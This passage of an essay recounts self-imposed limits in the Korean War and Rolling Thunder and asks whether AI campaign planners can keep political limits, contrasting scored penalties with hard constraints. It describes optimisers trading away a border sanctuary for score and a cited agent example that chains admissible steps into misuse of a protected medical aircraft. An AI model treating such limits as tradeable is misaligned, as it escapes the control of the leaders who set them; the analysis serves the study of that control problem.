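# Limited war and self-imposed restraint: can an AI campaign planner be given limits it will not trade away?

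## What is a limited war, and what would it mean for a machine to plan one?

A limited war is one in which at least one side deliberately does less than it could, by restricting its aims or the means, places or targets it uses. The encyclopedia article *Limited War*, from the Vietnam War years, defines the term by both ends and means. Each side wants far less than the complete subjection of the other and commits far less than its total military resources, so that civilian life and the armed forces survive largely intact and the fighting ends in a bargain. The term is also used more narrowly for any local war without nuclear weapons.

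A war's aims and means need not be equally limited. In the 1840s the United States took more than half of Mexico's territory with modest force. Warrington (1994), in *The American Approach to Limited War*, counts this as a limited war because of the means, although the aim was conquest. A war may also be limited for some participants but not others. The Korean War of 1950–53 was limited for the United States and China, but close to total for the two Korean governments, which were both fighting for their existence.

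Some wars stay small because no one is able to expand them. Eighteenth-century monarchies had little capacity to destroy one another's armies or occupy one another's countries, though their modest dynastic aims also limited their wars. After 1945 the great powers had more than enough capacity, and *Limited War* attributes the limits of that period largely to restraint. Only restraint produces a self-imposed limit, which is a restriction that a state adopts for its own political reasons, beyond what the law of war requires, and can lift by its own decision.

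Such limits fall into five kinds.

- **Territory.** During the Korean War Washington forbade its bombers to attack Chinese bases in Manchuria, just across the Yalu River.
- **Weapon.** The United States had nuclear weapons throughout the wars in Korea and Vietnam and used none.
- **Target.** In the early 1960s American strategists planned for a nuclear war in which the United States would strike missile bases and hold back from Soviet cities, to give Moscow a reason to spare American ones.
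- **Participants.** More than fifty limited wars broke out in the twenty years after 1945, and in none of them did the United States and the Soviet Union both fight openly.
- **Aim.** The United States gave up its goal of uniting Korea by force.

### The theory of the 1950s

Limited war became a doctrine in the United States after the Korean War, largely in reaction to the lesson President Eisenhower's administration had drawn from it, that the country could not afford more such wars. The administration proposed to meet even local, conventional attacks with nuclear weapons, and to deter both small and large wars by saying so. This was massive retaliation, the best-known part of a defence policy called the New Look. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007) traces modern thinking about limited war to four theorists who were dissatisfied with that policy: Bernard Brodie (1954),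 William Kaufmann (1956), Henry Kissinger (1957) and Robert Osgood (1957). The British writer Basil Liddell Hart had anticipated them between the world wars.

Kaufmann, Osgood and Kissinger, as Warrington summarises them, argued that no enemy would believe a threat to answer a small provocation with a nuclear attack, and that a state that could imagine only total victory had left itself no way to pursue a smaller one. They reasoned that both nuclear powers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons except in reply to nuclear weapons, which made general war unlikely but local aggression safer for the aggressor. If the United States faced such aggression without adequate conventional forces, it would have to choose between losing and starting a nuclear catastrophe. In their view, it therefore needed forces that could fight under constraints on weapons, targets and the zone of combat, with diplomatic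 channels open throughout, and it had to expect that the war would probably end without a clear victory.

Osgood wrote that "the decisive limitation upon war is the limitation of the objectives of war." The idea comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who saw war as an instrument of policy. He argued that the less one side demands, the less hard the other will fight to refuse it, and the less force either needs. President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted the doctrine of limited war in 1961 under the name of flexible and controlled response. In a later book, Osgood judged that the doctrine had survived Vietnam, though it was not necessarily as useful as before.

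All of this assumes that governments can control escalation, which some disputed. Soviet spokesmen insisted in public that any war between the superpowers would become nuclear. Kilgour and Zagare describe a school of spiral theorists who treated escalation as largely outside human control. Their own formal model fully supports neither side. In it, a challenger may provoke a defender, who may concede, reply in kind or escalate, and the challenger then decides whether to escalate in turn. If both sides prefer peace to a limited conflict and each knows exactly what the other prefers, the limited conflict never happens, because either the challenger holds back or the defender concedes at once. Limited conflict appears only under uncertainty, typically when a challenger wrongly expects a concession, meets resistance, and then stops because it correctly believes that the defender would match any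 further step. This result depends on the assumed preferences, since a state that prefers a limited war to peace can start one even with full information.

### Law, orders and political choice

Three sorts of rule restrain armed forces, and people often confuse them. The law of war consists of treaties and customs that bind every side, and no government can waive it alone. Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when, where, against whom and with what they may use force. A self-imposed limit is a political decision that usually reaches the troops as a rule of engagement. A pilot's list of banned targets may therefore include both a working hospital, which the law forbids bombing, and an enemy airfield across a border, which the law may well allow the pilot to bomb. A president can quickly cancel the airfield ban but has no power to cancel the hospital ban.

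The distinction between legal and political limits also applies to software. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules of engagement and targeting law already bind any software agent that works in a headquarters, and are not "preferences to be traded against utility". In its main example, which concerns the law, an agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest, and sends the aircraft over. Each step looks admissible by itself, but the free text of the manifest now mentions ammunition, and a medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses its protection and misuses the emblem. It seems right for the agent to treat legal and political bans as equally binding, but the people who write its instructions must be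 able to withdraw a political limit and must not be able to withdraw a legal one.

### How staffs make a campaign plan, and where software enters

A campaign is a series of operations directed at one strategic aim. Planning starts with guidance from political leaders and higher headquarters, who set the objectives and say what is off limits. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides the rest of the process into four steps. The staff analyses the mission, including its resources and constraints. It develops several courses of action, each a complete option for the campaign. It wargames these against the enemy's likely actions. The commander then compares the results and chooses. A political limit enters at the first step, as one of the constraints. If the staff omits it, the later steps will include options that the government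 has already ruled out.

*Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a study for the United States Air Force, reports that two shifts of planners spend 24 hours on the plan for a single day of air attacks. Military staffs have begun to give parts of this work to AI. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes how, in November 2025, teams at the command used three AI tools to help draft its 2026 campaign order. Staff members then checked the output, and an official called the method "AI generated, human curated". The Air Force has gone further in experiments. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) cites an Air Force colonel, John Ohlund, who said that two vendors' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems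 in an hour and ranked each one by the situation and the commander's intent. No commander reads some 300 options for every problem, so in practice the ranking determines which ones a human considers.

An AI planner is software that generates, compares or revises courses of action. It may search through possible plans for the one with the best score. It may follow a learned policy, which is a way of choosing actions that it developed by being rewarded in training. Walsh and colleagues trained a small program this way to position a surveillance aircraft in the video game *StarCraft II*, rewarding it for runs of correct identifications. Or it may use a language model, which reads orders and reports and writes out options. Older military systems relied on rules that experts wrote by hand, which were easy to inspect but hard to extend.

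Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, propose a design that combines several of these methods. A language model would interpret the operational plan, other models would read maps, images and sensor data, and wargaming models suited to each level of command would test the options. They do not describe a working system, and they add that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature real systems are.

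Thunderforge is the best-known real programme. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes a prototype meant to speed up large-scale military planning. It combines language models, AI-driven simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming", according to a statement from the unit quoted by Defense One (2025). The first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which are to use it for developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment. DefenseScoop (2025) reports plans to extend it across the armed forces if it meets expectations. The Indo-Pacific command later prepared to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy,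 according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

Most public information about how much Thunderforge does unaided comes from the people building or buying it. The original solicitation, quoted by DefenseScoop, called for faster planning that would preserve "human judgment". The developers stress that the agents will always work under human oversight, and The Maritime Executive relays the view that the largest gain may be mundane, saving staffs the hundreds of hours they now spend collating logistical data. Tadross and Jonker (2026) are more ambitious in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's website. They write that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. Commanders should move from being "in the loop", where they review each item, to being "on the loop", where they set the intent and supervise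 the machine's reasoning. They also promise test regimes that will keep such systems within rules of engagement and "policy envelopes", but they do not explain how an envelope would be built into the software. The speed figure in the title of Scale AI's sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, is the vendor's own.

On this evidence, Thunderforge proposes plans and people decide, which is somewhat reassuring, but less than it sounds. Kekatos and colleagues observe that a system is not advisory in any useful sense if it can open a channel and release data by itself. Even a planner that only makes recommendations influences the decision through what it leaves out and what it puts first.

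### Scoring a plan

Software needs a score to rank courses of action. Walsh and colleagues built a simple case with 50 possible air missions, 20 aircraft at eight bases, four tankers and 24 hours. Each mission had a value that reflected its priority, and a plan's score was the sum of the values of the missions it included. An optimising program searched for the highest sum. A cruder program took the missions strictly in order of importance and, within two seconds, produced a plan within 17 per cent of the best possible score. The optimiser needed ten hours to come within 2 per cent. It did better in part because it would skip an important mission to free aircraft for several lesser ones. A program that maximises a sum can trade anything that counts towards the score for anything else that does.

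Some requirements were hard constraints, kept separate from the score. Every acceptable plan had to meet them, however much it might gain by breaking them. An aircraft had to have enough fuel to get home, and it could not fly again until a ground crew had serviced and rearmed it. The researchers also preferred that the aircraft on a mission come from as few bases as possible, since communications between bases might fail. They expressed this preference as a penalty, an amount subtracted from a plan's score. The penalty reduced the average number of bases per mission from 1.9 to 1.4 without changing the total mission value, though some missions still drew on several bases.

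A penalty and a hard constraint work differently when applied to a sanctuary, which is territory from which an enemy draws support but which the other side chooses not to attack. In a simple example, a plan to bomb supply depots inside the sanctuary scores 100, and a plan to bomb only the roads outside it scores 70. With a penalty of 20 for crossing the border, the first plan wins by 80 to 70. With a penalty of 40, it loses by 60 to 70. The enemy then notices that the sanctuary is safe and moves more supplies there. The first plan is now worth 120 before the penalty and 80 after it, so it wins again although nobody has changed the policy. A hard constraint would have excluded the plan from the ranking, however high its score.

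Still, the hard constraints in the air-planning case had a physical backing that political limits lack. An aircraft without fuel cannot fly, whatever the software recommends, but nothing physical keeps a bomber out of a sanctuary. A hard constraint can also become negotiable. Walsh and colleagues suggest setting a ceiling on the total risk of a plan, finding the best plan beneath it, then raising the ceiling slightly and solving again, until a curve shows how much mission value each extra bit of risk would add. The ceiling is absolute within each run but changes from one run to the next. A planner that treated a border as absolute could draw the same sort of curve for its commanders every morning, showing how much mission value they were giving up by respecting the border.

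A self-imposed limit matters mainly when keeping it means giving up a military advantage, since otherwise no one would need to enforce it. In those same cases, an AI planner searching for the highest-scoring plan will break the limit. The question is whether a state can give the planner its political limits as prohibitions that no military gain outweighs, while its leaders keep the power to lift them. Governments have tried to impose such limits on human planners since the Korean War, with mixed success.

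## How did both sides keep the Korean War limited?

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South, and ended in an armistice on 27 July 1953. By mid-September 1950 the defenders held only a small area around the port of Pusan, in the far south-east. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander of the United Nations force, then landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, and drove what was left of it across the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas since 1945. As his troops neared the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, the Chinese army entered the war and pushed them back south of the parallel. According to Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), offensives by both sides from the spring of 1951 achieved little except heavy casualties.

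Each side left alone targets that it had good military reasons to hit. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces a list of these restraints from the American economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). The United States did not bomb across the Yalu or anywhere else in China, and it did not use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack the American bases in Japan, and they attacked American ships at sea only with guns on shore. By Schelling's account they also bombed nothing in South Korea, not even Pusan. The ships were a tempting target, since by 1952 the US Navy kept two aircraft carriers off the east coast that generally launched their strikes from within 50 miles of land (Military History Now, *Panther vs MiG*, 2022). American commanders did not count on this restraint, and in the spring of 1951 Time's *War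 Gloom Again* reported their worry that enemy aircraft would next strike UN ground troops and airfields.

### The air war that both governments hid

American and Soviet pilots fought each other over North Korea, and for decades neither government admitted it. Moscow stationed regiments of MiG-15 jet fighters, each with 35 to 40 aircraft, on Chinese airfields in Manchuria. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* dates their first contact with the US Air Force to November 1950, so Slantchev's date of 1951 for the arrival of Soviet pilots is too late. The pilots were officially Chinese, but Washington knew they were Soviet. American Heritage's *Attack Sabres*, a memoir by one of the US Air Force's Russian linguists, describes how his unit in Seoul listened to Soviet pilots flying from the airfields around Antung, just north of the Yalu, which were off limits to American bombers.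 On 18 November 1952, the two countries' jets fought near the carrier *Oriskany*, less than 100 miles from the Soviet bases at Vladivostok. According to Military History Now, the battle was not officially acknowledged.

The political scientist Austin Carson explains the silence in *Secret Wars* (2018). As ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* summarises him, covert intervention hides a clash from people at home who might demand a bigger war, and other governments can read the secrecy as a sign that the intervention will stay small. American RadioWorks carries a similar explanation of President Truman's conduct, that he feared a domestic outcry for war against the Soviet Union. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) claims more generally that secrecy can help adversaries keep a war limited.

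Most of this came to light only after the Cold War. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts that interviews with former Soviet pilots and access to Soviet archives exposed the fighting in the early 1990s. American intelligence documents then showed that Washington had known about it and had worked to keep it secret. According to Lawfare, the secret held for about half a century. In 1966, Schelling doubted the belief that any battle between American and Soviet troops would amount to general war. The earlier fighting in Korea supports his doubt, at least for combat between pilots whom neither government acknowledged.

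### Why a bargain without words needs a landmark

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained how enemies could settle on such limits without negotiating them. He observed that the two sides in a limited war want different outcomes, but both want to avoid a far more destructive war. Both can therefore gain from a tacit bargain, in which each observes a restriction because the other does. They cannot work out which restriction to choose by logic alone, because how far each side should go depends on where it expects the other to stop, and the other is reasoning in the same way. Schelling argued that they converge on a focal point, a conspicuous stopping place such as a river or a class of weapon.

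He tested the idea on an informal sample of people with paper puzzles. In one, two commanders who could not communicate each had to draw on a map the line that their troops would occupy. Each wanted as much land as possible, but if the lines overlapped or left a noticeable gap, the troops would fight and both sides would suffer. Twenty-eight people drew their line exactly along the river. Another 15 avoided it and produced 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them matched.

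A focal point can favour one side. In another puzzle, two players won money if they both chose heads or both chose tails. Heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and tails paid A $2 and B $3. Fifteen of the 22 people in B's position still chose heads, apparently because they expected A to. Schelling concluded that a government may have to accept a limit that favours its enemy, because no other limit is plain enough for both sides to recognise.

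For the same reason, tacit limits have to rest on differences of kind rather than degree. Both sides in the Second World War could keep to "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. A ceiling on the size of nuclear weapons would have had the same problem. The Yalu was distinctive both as a river and as a national boundary. An army that falls back to a river shows where it means to stand, but if it falls back a mile further, the enemy has no reason to think it will not go another mile.

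A broken limit is hard to restore because neither side can still expect the other to stop there. The two sides must find a new limit while the war is widening, and they may not recognise the same one in time. A nuclear strike on one uniquely important bridge, for example, would make it easier to argue for a second target that was almost as important, and then for a third. Schelling thought that a government might accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the rules. He also thought that not using nuclear weapons in Korea had set a precedent, which strengthened what strategists call the nuclear firebreak.

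The puzzles show that people can coordinate without talking when each knows that the other is trying to. Governments at war cannot be sure of this, and Schelling did not claim that his analysis made tacit agreement likely. He found the limits in Korea and the absence of gas in the Second World War more persuasive than his own argument. Korea was one of the cases he reasoned from, so it is a poor independent test of the theory. The American military records of November 1950 are more useful because they contain the reasons officials gave one another at the time.

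### The Yalu bridges

Between 14 October and 1 November 1950, about 80,000 Chinese soldiers, whom Beijing described as volunteers, crossed the Yalu into Korea. According to *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter from the US Army's official history copied on Korean War Online, MacArthur advised Washington on 4 November against hasty conclusions. The next day he ordered his air commander, General George Stratemeyer, to destroy the Korean ends of all the bridges from Manchuria without violating the border.

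Stratemeyer's message reporting the order reached Washington about three and a half hours before the bombers were due to take off. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, doubted that the bridges were worth the risk of hitting Chinese territory. Dean Rusk of the State Department pointed out that the United States had promised to consult Britain before taking any action that might involve attacks on Manchuria. Stray bombs would also jeopardise the United Nations resolution that the United States was seeking against China's intervention, and China might invoke its treaty with the Soviet Union. Truman said that he would approve the raid only if MacArthur's troops faced an immediate and serious threat, and MacArthur had reported none. Eighty minutes before takeoff, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, told MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles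 of the border.

MacArthur protested the same day that men and supplies were pouring across the bridges, that every hour of delay would mean more American and other United Nations casualties, and that the President should be told. Truman still worried about bombing Manchuria by mistake, but he deferred to MacArthur as the commander on the spot. In a telegram, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) authorised MacArthur to bomb the "Korean end of Yalu bridges" if he still considered this essential to the safety of his forces. They excluded dams and power plants on the river and told him to take extreme care not to violate Manchurian territory or airspace, because the United States had a vital interest in keeping the war inside Korea.

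MacArthur's own order had already named only the Korean ends of the bridges and spared the hydroelectric plants, so this telegram did not impose those limits on an unwilling general. Washington and MacArthur disagreed about how near the border he could bomb and who had the authority to decide. Washington lifted the five-mile ban within hours when MacArthur reported danger, much as a large enough gain outweighs a penalty in a planner's score. But it still did not let bombers cross the border, whatever he reported.

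The ban on flying over Manchuria put bomber crews in greater danger. General Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded them, later told the Senate that the bends of the Yalu left only one line of approach to the main bridges at Antung that did not cross Manchuria. The enemy set up anti-aircraft guns along it. Enemy fighters flew level with the bombers on the far side of the river, climbed, swooped on them at about the moment of bomb release, and turned back into Manchuria. Anti-aircraft fire kept the bombers above 20,000 feet. Their orders allowed only visual bombing, so they went to other targets when cloud covered a bridge. By the end of November American aircraft had cut four of the international bridges and damaged most of the others, but the Yalu was freezing by then and Chinese troops could cross on the ice.

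### Inside the limits

The order of 5 November covered much more than bridges. From the Yalu southwards, Stratemeyer's aircraft were to destroy "every means of communication and every installation, factory, city, and village", except the port of Rashin and the hydroelectric plants. As one result, according to Time's *Air War Busiest Week*, 300 fighters and 79 B-29 heavy bombers dropped 630 tons of bombs on Sinuiju, a city of 100,000 people at the Korean end of the Antung bridges. American aircraft could bomb only up to the middle of the river.

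Schelling called the war "all out" within its limits, and compared its density of fire and manpower to that of the campaigns of both world wars. The limits mainly protected China, Japan and the Soviet Union. They gave the people of North Korean cities almost no protection, and the country's power supply only limited, temporary protection. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 19 June 1952, with Truman's approval, the Joint Chiefs lifted the restrictions on attacking the hydroelectric plants along the Yalu. The raids began four days later. China and the Soviet Union did not respond by extending the war beyond Korea, so the other limits held.

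### MacArthur's challenge

In late November 1950 about 300,000 Chinese troops attacked, and MacArthur told Washington, in a message printed on Korean War Online, that "we face an entirely new war". He had already complained of the "privileged sanctuary" across the Yalu, as Time's *Winter War* reported. According to Slantchev, he now argued for blockading China by sea, bombing its military and industrial installations, using Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan, and possibly using nuclear weapons. Proposals to let pilots chase attackers into Manchuria, known as hot pursuit, had not been adopted.

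Part of MacArthur's argument was hard to answer. Washington had earlier declined a Nationalist offer of 33,000 men, partly, he believed, to avoid giving Beijing an excuse to enter the war. After Beijing entered, he told the Joint Chiefs that this reason no longer held, as another chapter on Korean War Online recounts. The same reasoning applies to the ban on bombing Manchuria, so far as the ban was meant to keep China out.

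The administration answered that the war could still grow much larger. The Soviet Union was officially not in the war, but it had a treaty that China could invoke. In an estimate of 6 November, American intelligence had warned that each side might keep adding forces to check the other until the fighting led to general war. The United Nations force also had no strength to spare. In the spring of 1951 General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that a million Communist troops had assembled in Manchuria. By Time magazine's count, this gave the enemy 1.7 million men in all, against 275,000 for the United Nations.

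Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April 1951 for campaigning in public against the policy of limited war. MacArthur had publicly called on the Chinese to surrender while the administration was trying to open negotiations. A congressman had then read out a letter in which MacArthur complained that he was fighting Europe's war with arms while the diplomats there fought it with words. Later critics of limited war made him their symbol, though he had obeyed, under protest, when the Joint Chiefs stopped his raid on the bridges.

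MacArthur's dismissal did not make the limits permanent. In September 1952, when the truce talks were failing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1952) told their commanders in the Pacific that it might become advisable to recommend lifting almost every restriction. The only ones left would be the bans on attacking the Soviet Union and on using atomic or chemical weapons beyond what the government had already authorised. According to Slantchev, President-elect Dwight Eisenhower warned in December that the United States would use nuclear weapons unless the war ended.

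### Was it a bargain?

Lack of means explains part of the restraint on the Communist side. In October 1950 the Chinese air force had about 200 combat aircraft, and many of its pilots needed more training, so it could hardly have mounted a bombing campaign against Japan. But the Soviet Union could certainly have attacked the American fleet from its bases at Vladivostok. Lack of means also cannot explain the American ban on bombing Manchuria, since a bomber that could reach Sinuiju could reach Antung, just across the Yalu River.

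Shortages explain more of the restraint, but not all of it. MacArthur's headquarters complained in November 1950 that it had been seriously understrength throughout the war, which made a ground war against China unattractive. The United States also had reason to save its atomic bombs if it expected to need them against the Soviet Union. But bombing a few Manchurian airfields would have required no extra infantry. And if scarcity were the only reason for withholding atomic weapons, the ban should have weakened as the stockpile grew. Yet in 1952, when the Joint Chiefs were thinking of lifting other restrictions, they still treated atomic weapons separately.

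Fear for Europe and pressure from allies were probably Washington's main reasons for wanting limits, and neither required an understanding with the enemy. American war plans in 1950, described in a further chapter on Korean War Online, called for an offensive in western Eurasia and a defensive stance in the Far East if the Soviet Union attacked. A large war in China would have used up forces meant for the more important theatre. The order postponing the bridge raid cited the promise to Britain, which is clear evidence of allied pressure.

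If there was a bargain, each side's restraint should have depended on the other's. Some evidence suggests that American restraint did. According to Korean War Online, the State Department wanted the French premier, René Pleven, to know that the United States would bomb the Manchurian bases if large-scale air attacks on United Nations troops came from them, and the Joint Chiefs agreed. This fits Schelling's account well, but the message was for an ally, and the condition could hold the enemy to a bargain only if the enemy knew of it or guessed it.

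Breaches of the limits did not always widen the war. On 8 October 1950 two American jets strafed a Soviet airfield about 60 miles beyond the Korean border because of a navigational error, and the Korean War Educator reports that the pilots were punished. The Army's historians count at least three mistaken attacks on Manchurian or Siberian targets by early November. None of them widened the war, presumably because an isolated mistake did not look like a new policy. The United Nations advance across the 38th parallel was deliberate, and Slantchev calculates that more than four-fifths of American casualties came after it. China had warned against the advance, but Schelling thought it intervened mainly from the military need to stop an American conquest of Korea, rather than to punish a broken rule. The parallel eventually became a stopping place again, so a broken limit can be restored, though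 in this case only after a much larger war.

The most likely explanation combines these motives with Schelling's landmarks. Washington had reasons to stop somewhere, because it feared a wider war and had to consider the needs of its alliance, and the Yalu was a line its enemies could see. Calling this restraint a full tacit bargain would require better evidence that Moscow and Beijing spared Japan and the fleet because the Americans spared Manchuria.

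Soviet records suggest that Stalin was anxious to avoid an open war with the United States, whatever limits Washington observed. Truman took the invasion for a Soviet probe of Western resolve, but Slantchev, drawing on declassified material, argues that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, initiated it and that Stalin approved the plan only after being assured that the United States would not intervene. When it did, Stalin ordered Soviet ships to keep clear of the war zone, and he later refused to provide air support for the Chinese crossing of the Yalu. American officials could not have known this in November 1950, and Stalin's caution might not have survived an American bombing campaign against his Chinese ally.

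## What limits did Washington put on the bombing of North Vietnam, and what did they do?

Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam, ran from March 1965 to November 1968. North Vietnam's Communist government was directing and supplying the Viet Cong insurgency against the American-backed government of South Vietnam. According to Cox's *Rolling Thunder* (2018), a short Navy history, Washington wanted the bombing to discourage that support.

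*To Hanoi and Back* (Thompson, 2000), an official Air Force history, explains that President Lyndon Johnson also feared a second massive Chinese intervention, after the one in Korea. He forbade American troops to invade the North, and his government publicly guaranteed that the Communist state there would survive. He took a closer part in choosing targets and tactics than any earlier president had.

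The first raids, on 2 March 1965, struck an ammunition depot 10 miles north of the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams and a naval base 65 miles from it. Officials in Washington had chosen the targets and the timing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005). The next mission came almost two weeks later.

### Who chose the targets

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had a list of 94 targets and wanted to move quickly. According to Parks (1982), in *Rolling Thunder*, their proposed schedule included two weeks for cutting supply routes south of the 20th parallel and six weeks for cutting the road and rail links with China. They also wanted to attack the ports and mine the harbour at Haiphong, the country's main port.

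The administration used the Joint Chiefs' target list but rejected their pace. By the end of 1965 the Chiefs had lengthened the list to 236 targets, but Washington was releasing only a few new ones each week. The fullest account is the Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* describes the Papers as a secret 47-volume study that the Defense Department completed in 1968 and newspapers revealed in 1971.

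Commanders submitted their proposals in weekly packages, then in fortnightly ones later in 1965. Senior officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House reviewed each package. Johnson and his closest advisers settled some of the most sensitive questions at their Tuesday lunches. Officials also discouraged commanders from preparing longer campaign plans, because an approved plan would have given them more freedom in the field.

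About three-quarters of the attack sorties in 1965 (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) were flown on "armed reconnaissance" missions, in which pilots looked for trucks, trains, ferries and other targets of opportunity instead of attacking listed targets. Washington still decided what kinds of target the pilots could hit and where they could look, and it capped the number of missions, at 600 a week from October. It also restricted the use of B-52 heavy bombers, which the Air Force had proposed using throughout the North from the start. According to Thompson, Johnson allowed none there until April 1966, and then only against depots and supply routes near the borders with South Vietnam and Laos.

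### Circles on the map

The best-known limits were geographical. The Pentagon Papers give the distances, in nautical miles of about 1.15 ordinary miles each.

| Area | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, the capital | Sanctuary within 30 nautical miles of the centre | 1965 |
| Haiphong | Sanctuary within 10 nautical miles of the centre | 1965 |
| Chinese border, north-west | Buffer of 30 nautical miles | 1965 |
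| Chinese border, north-east | Buffer of 25 nautical miles | 1965 |
| Hanoi | No attack within 10 nautical miles unless the President specifically authorised it; a similar zone round Haiphong | From 23 December 1966 |
| Hanoi and Haiphong | No bombing within 5 nautical miles | From 3 January 1968 |

The 1965 zones covered much of what was worth bombing. A CIA report quoted in the Pentagon Papers estimated that the restrictions protected almost 80 per cent of the country's small modern industrial economy and 75 per cent of its population. In *Rules of Defeat*, an Air University study, Drake complains that American fighters were not allowed to bomb military targets in Hanoi and Haiphong for over a year.

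The sanctuaries grew out of a dispute over North Vietnam's first surface-to-air missile sites. American reconnaissance found the sites under construction in 1965, and Washington refused the military's request to destroy them before they were finished. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, later wrote that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, had ridiculed the request. According to Westmoreland, McNaughton thought the Russians had supplied the missiles only to appease Hanoi, and civilian theorists believed that sparing the sites would signal the North Vietnamese not to use them. Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, repeats the story but warns that Westmoreland was bitter and seems to have heard it secondhand.

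In July 1965 a missile shot down an American F-4 fighter. The next month Washington let pilots attack any missile site that photographs showed to be occupied, except near Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border. Those excepted areas became fixed sanctuaries. North Vietnam then concentrated its missiles inside the Hanoi–Haiphong sanctuary, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts*.

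### What Hanoi was meant to infer

Rolling Thunder used graduated pressure, raising the level of force step by step so that the enemy would yield to the prospect of more. In November 1964 a working group of officials had given Johnson three options. He could carry on as before and retaliate for particular attacks, bomb heavily and resist negotiations until the United States had what it wanted, or increase the pressure slowly while offering to stop and talk. Rosen judges that Johnson's conduct of the war came closest to the third option.

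Officials apparently accepted the military's view that slow bombing would put less pressure on Hanoi than all-out bombing. They still preferred it because they thought all-out bombing was much more likely to widen the war and would suggest that the United States had larger aims than it did.

The theory depended on targets the Americans had not yet bombed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Johnson on 30 July 1965 that the pressure on Hanoi came from "the credible threat of future destruction", which it could avoid by negotiating. Planners therefore spared the valuable targets round Hanoi and Haiphong to avoid "killing the hostage". As the bombing moved north across the 19th parallel and then the 20th, they wanted Hanoi to conclude that its industry would be next. The Americans would pause the bombing to show that it could stop, then resume it to show that refusing to talk had consequences.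 McNaughton compared this to a ratchet, which slackens a little between turns and then tightens further.

Two bombing pauses in the first year failed to produce talks. The first, in May 1965, lasted five days, and Washington kept it so secret beforehand that diplomats could not prepare for it. The second lasted 37 days, from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966.

The signal was hard to read because light bombing of minor targets could mean either that heavier bombing was coming or that Washington was reluctant to do more. The Pentagon Papers conclude that the early campaign was too light and its signal too uncertain. The industry that Washington was threatening was also worth less than the theory required. Modern industry produced only about 12 per cent of North Vietnam's national income, and the Joint Chiefs had originally found just eight industrial installations worth listing. Analysts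 had plausibly assumed that a poor country would value its few factories all the more, but Hanoi prepared to lose them.

Washington was also addressing several audiences. It told the American public that it was bombing to reduce infiltration, the movement of men and supplies into the South, although the early campaign was aimed at Hanoi's will. Anyone in Hanoi who believed the public explanation would have expected more attacks on roads and depots and had little reason to fear for the factories. McNamara wanted the long pause partly to prepare American opinion for a bigger war. Other officials worried that the pause would make Hanoi think Washington was giving in to international protest.

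Some of the timing was accidental. American aircraft struck Hanoi heavily on December 13 and 14, 1966, just when contacts through Polish diplomats seemed promising. Officials in Hanoi could reasonably have seen the strikes as a deliberate message.

Graduated pressure also had a problem that better communication could not easily have solved. The limits had to look temporary to frighten Hanoi but permanent to reassure China, and both governments were watching the same campaign. Because Washington kept moving the limits, they gave Hanoi and Beijing none of Schelling's landmarks, except perhaps the Chinese border and the ban on invasion.

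### The fuel strikes of 1966

North Vietnam imported its petroleum and kept most of it in a few large depots. In August 1965 McNamara gave Congress three reasons for not bombing the Haiphong depot. The first two were that destroying it might not reduce supplies to the South and would raise the risk of Chinese participation. The third was Westmoreland's view that the enemy would retaliate against the depots outside Saigon, which made up 80 per cent of South Vietnam's petroleum storage. This last reason resembles a tacit bargain in which each side spares the other's fuel.

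In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs proposed a systematic attack on the fuel system. By March 1966 they were calling it the most important action the President had not yet approved and predicting that it would directly reduce infiltration. Walt Rostow, one of Johnson's advisers, pointed to the results of similar attacks on Germany in the Second World War. McNamara changed his mind in March and recommended striking seven of the nine storage sites the Joint Chiefs had proposed.

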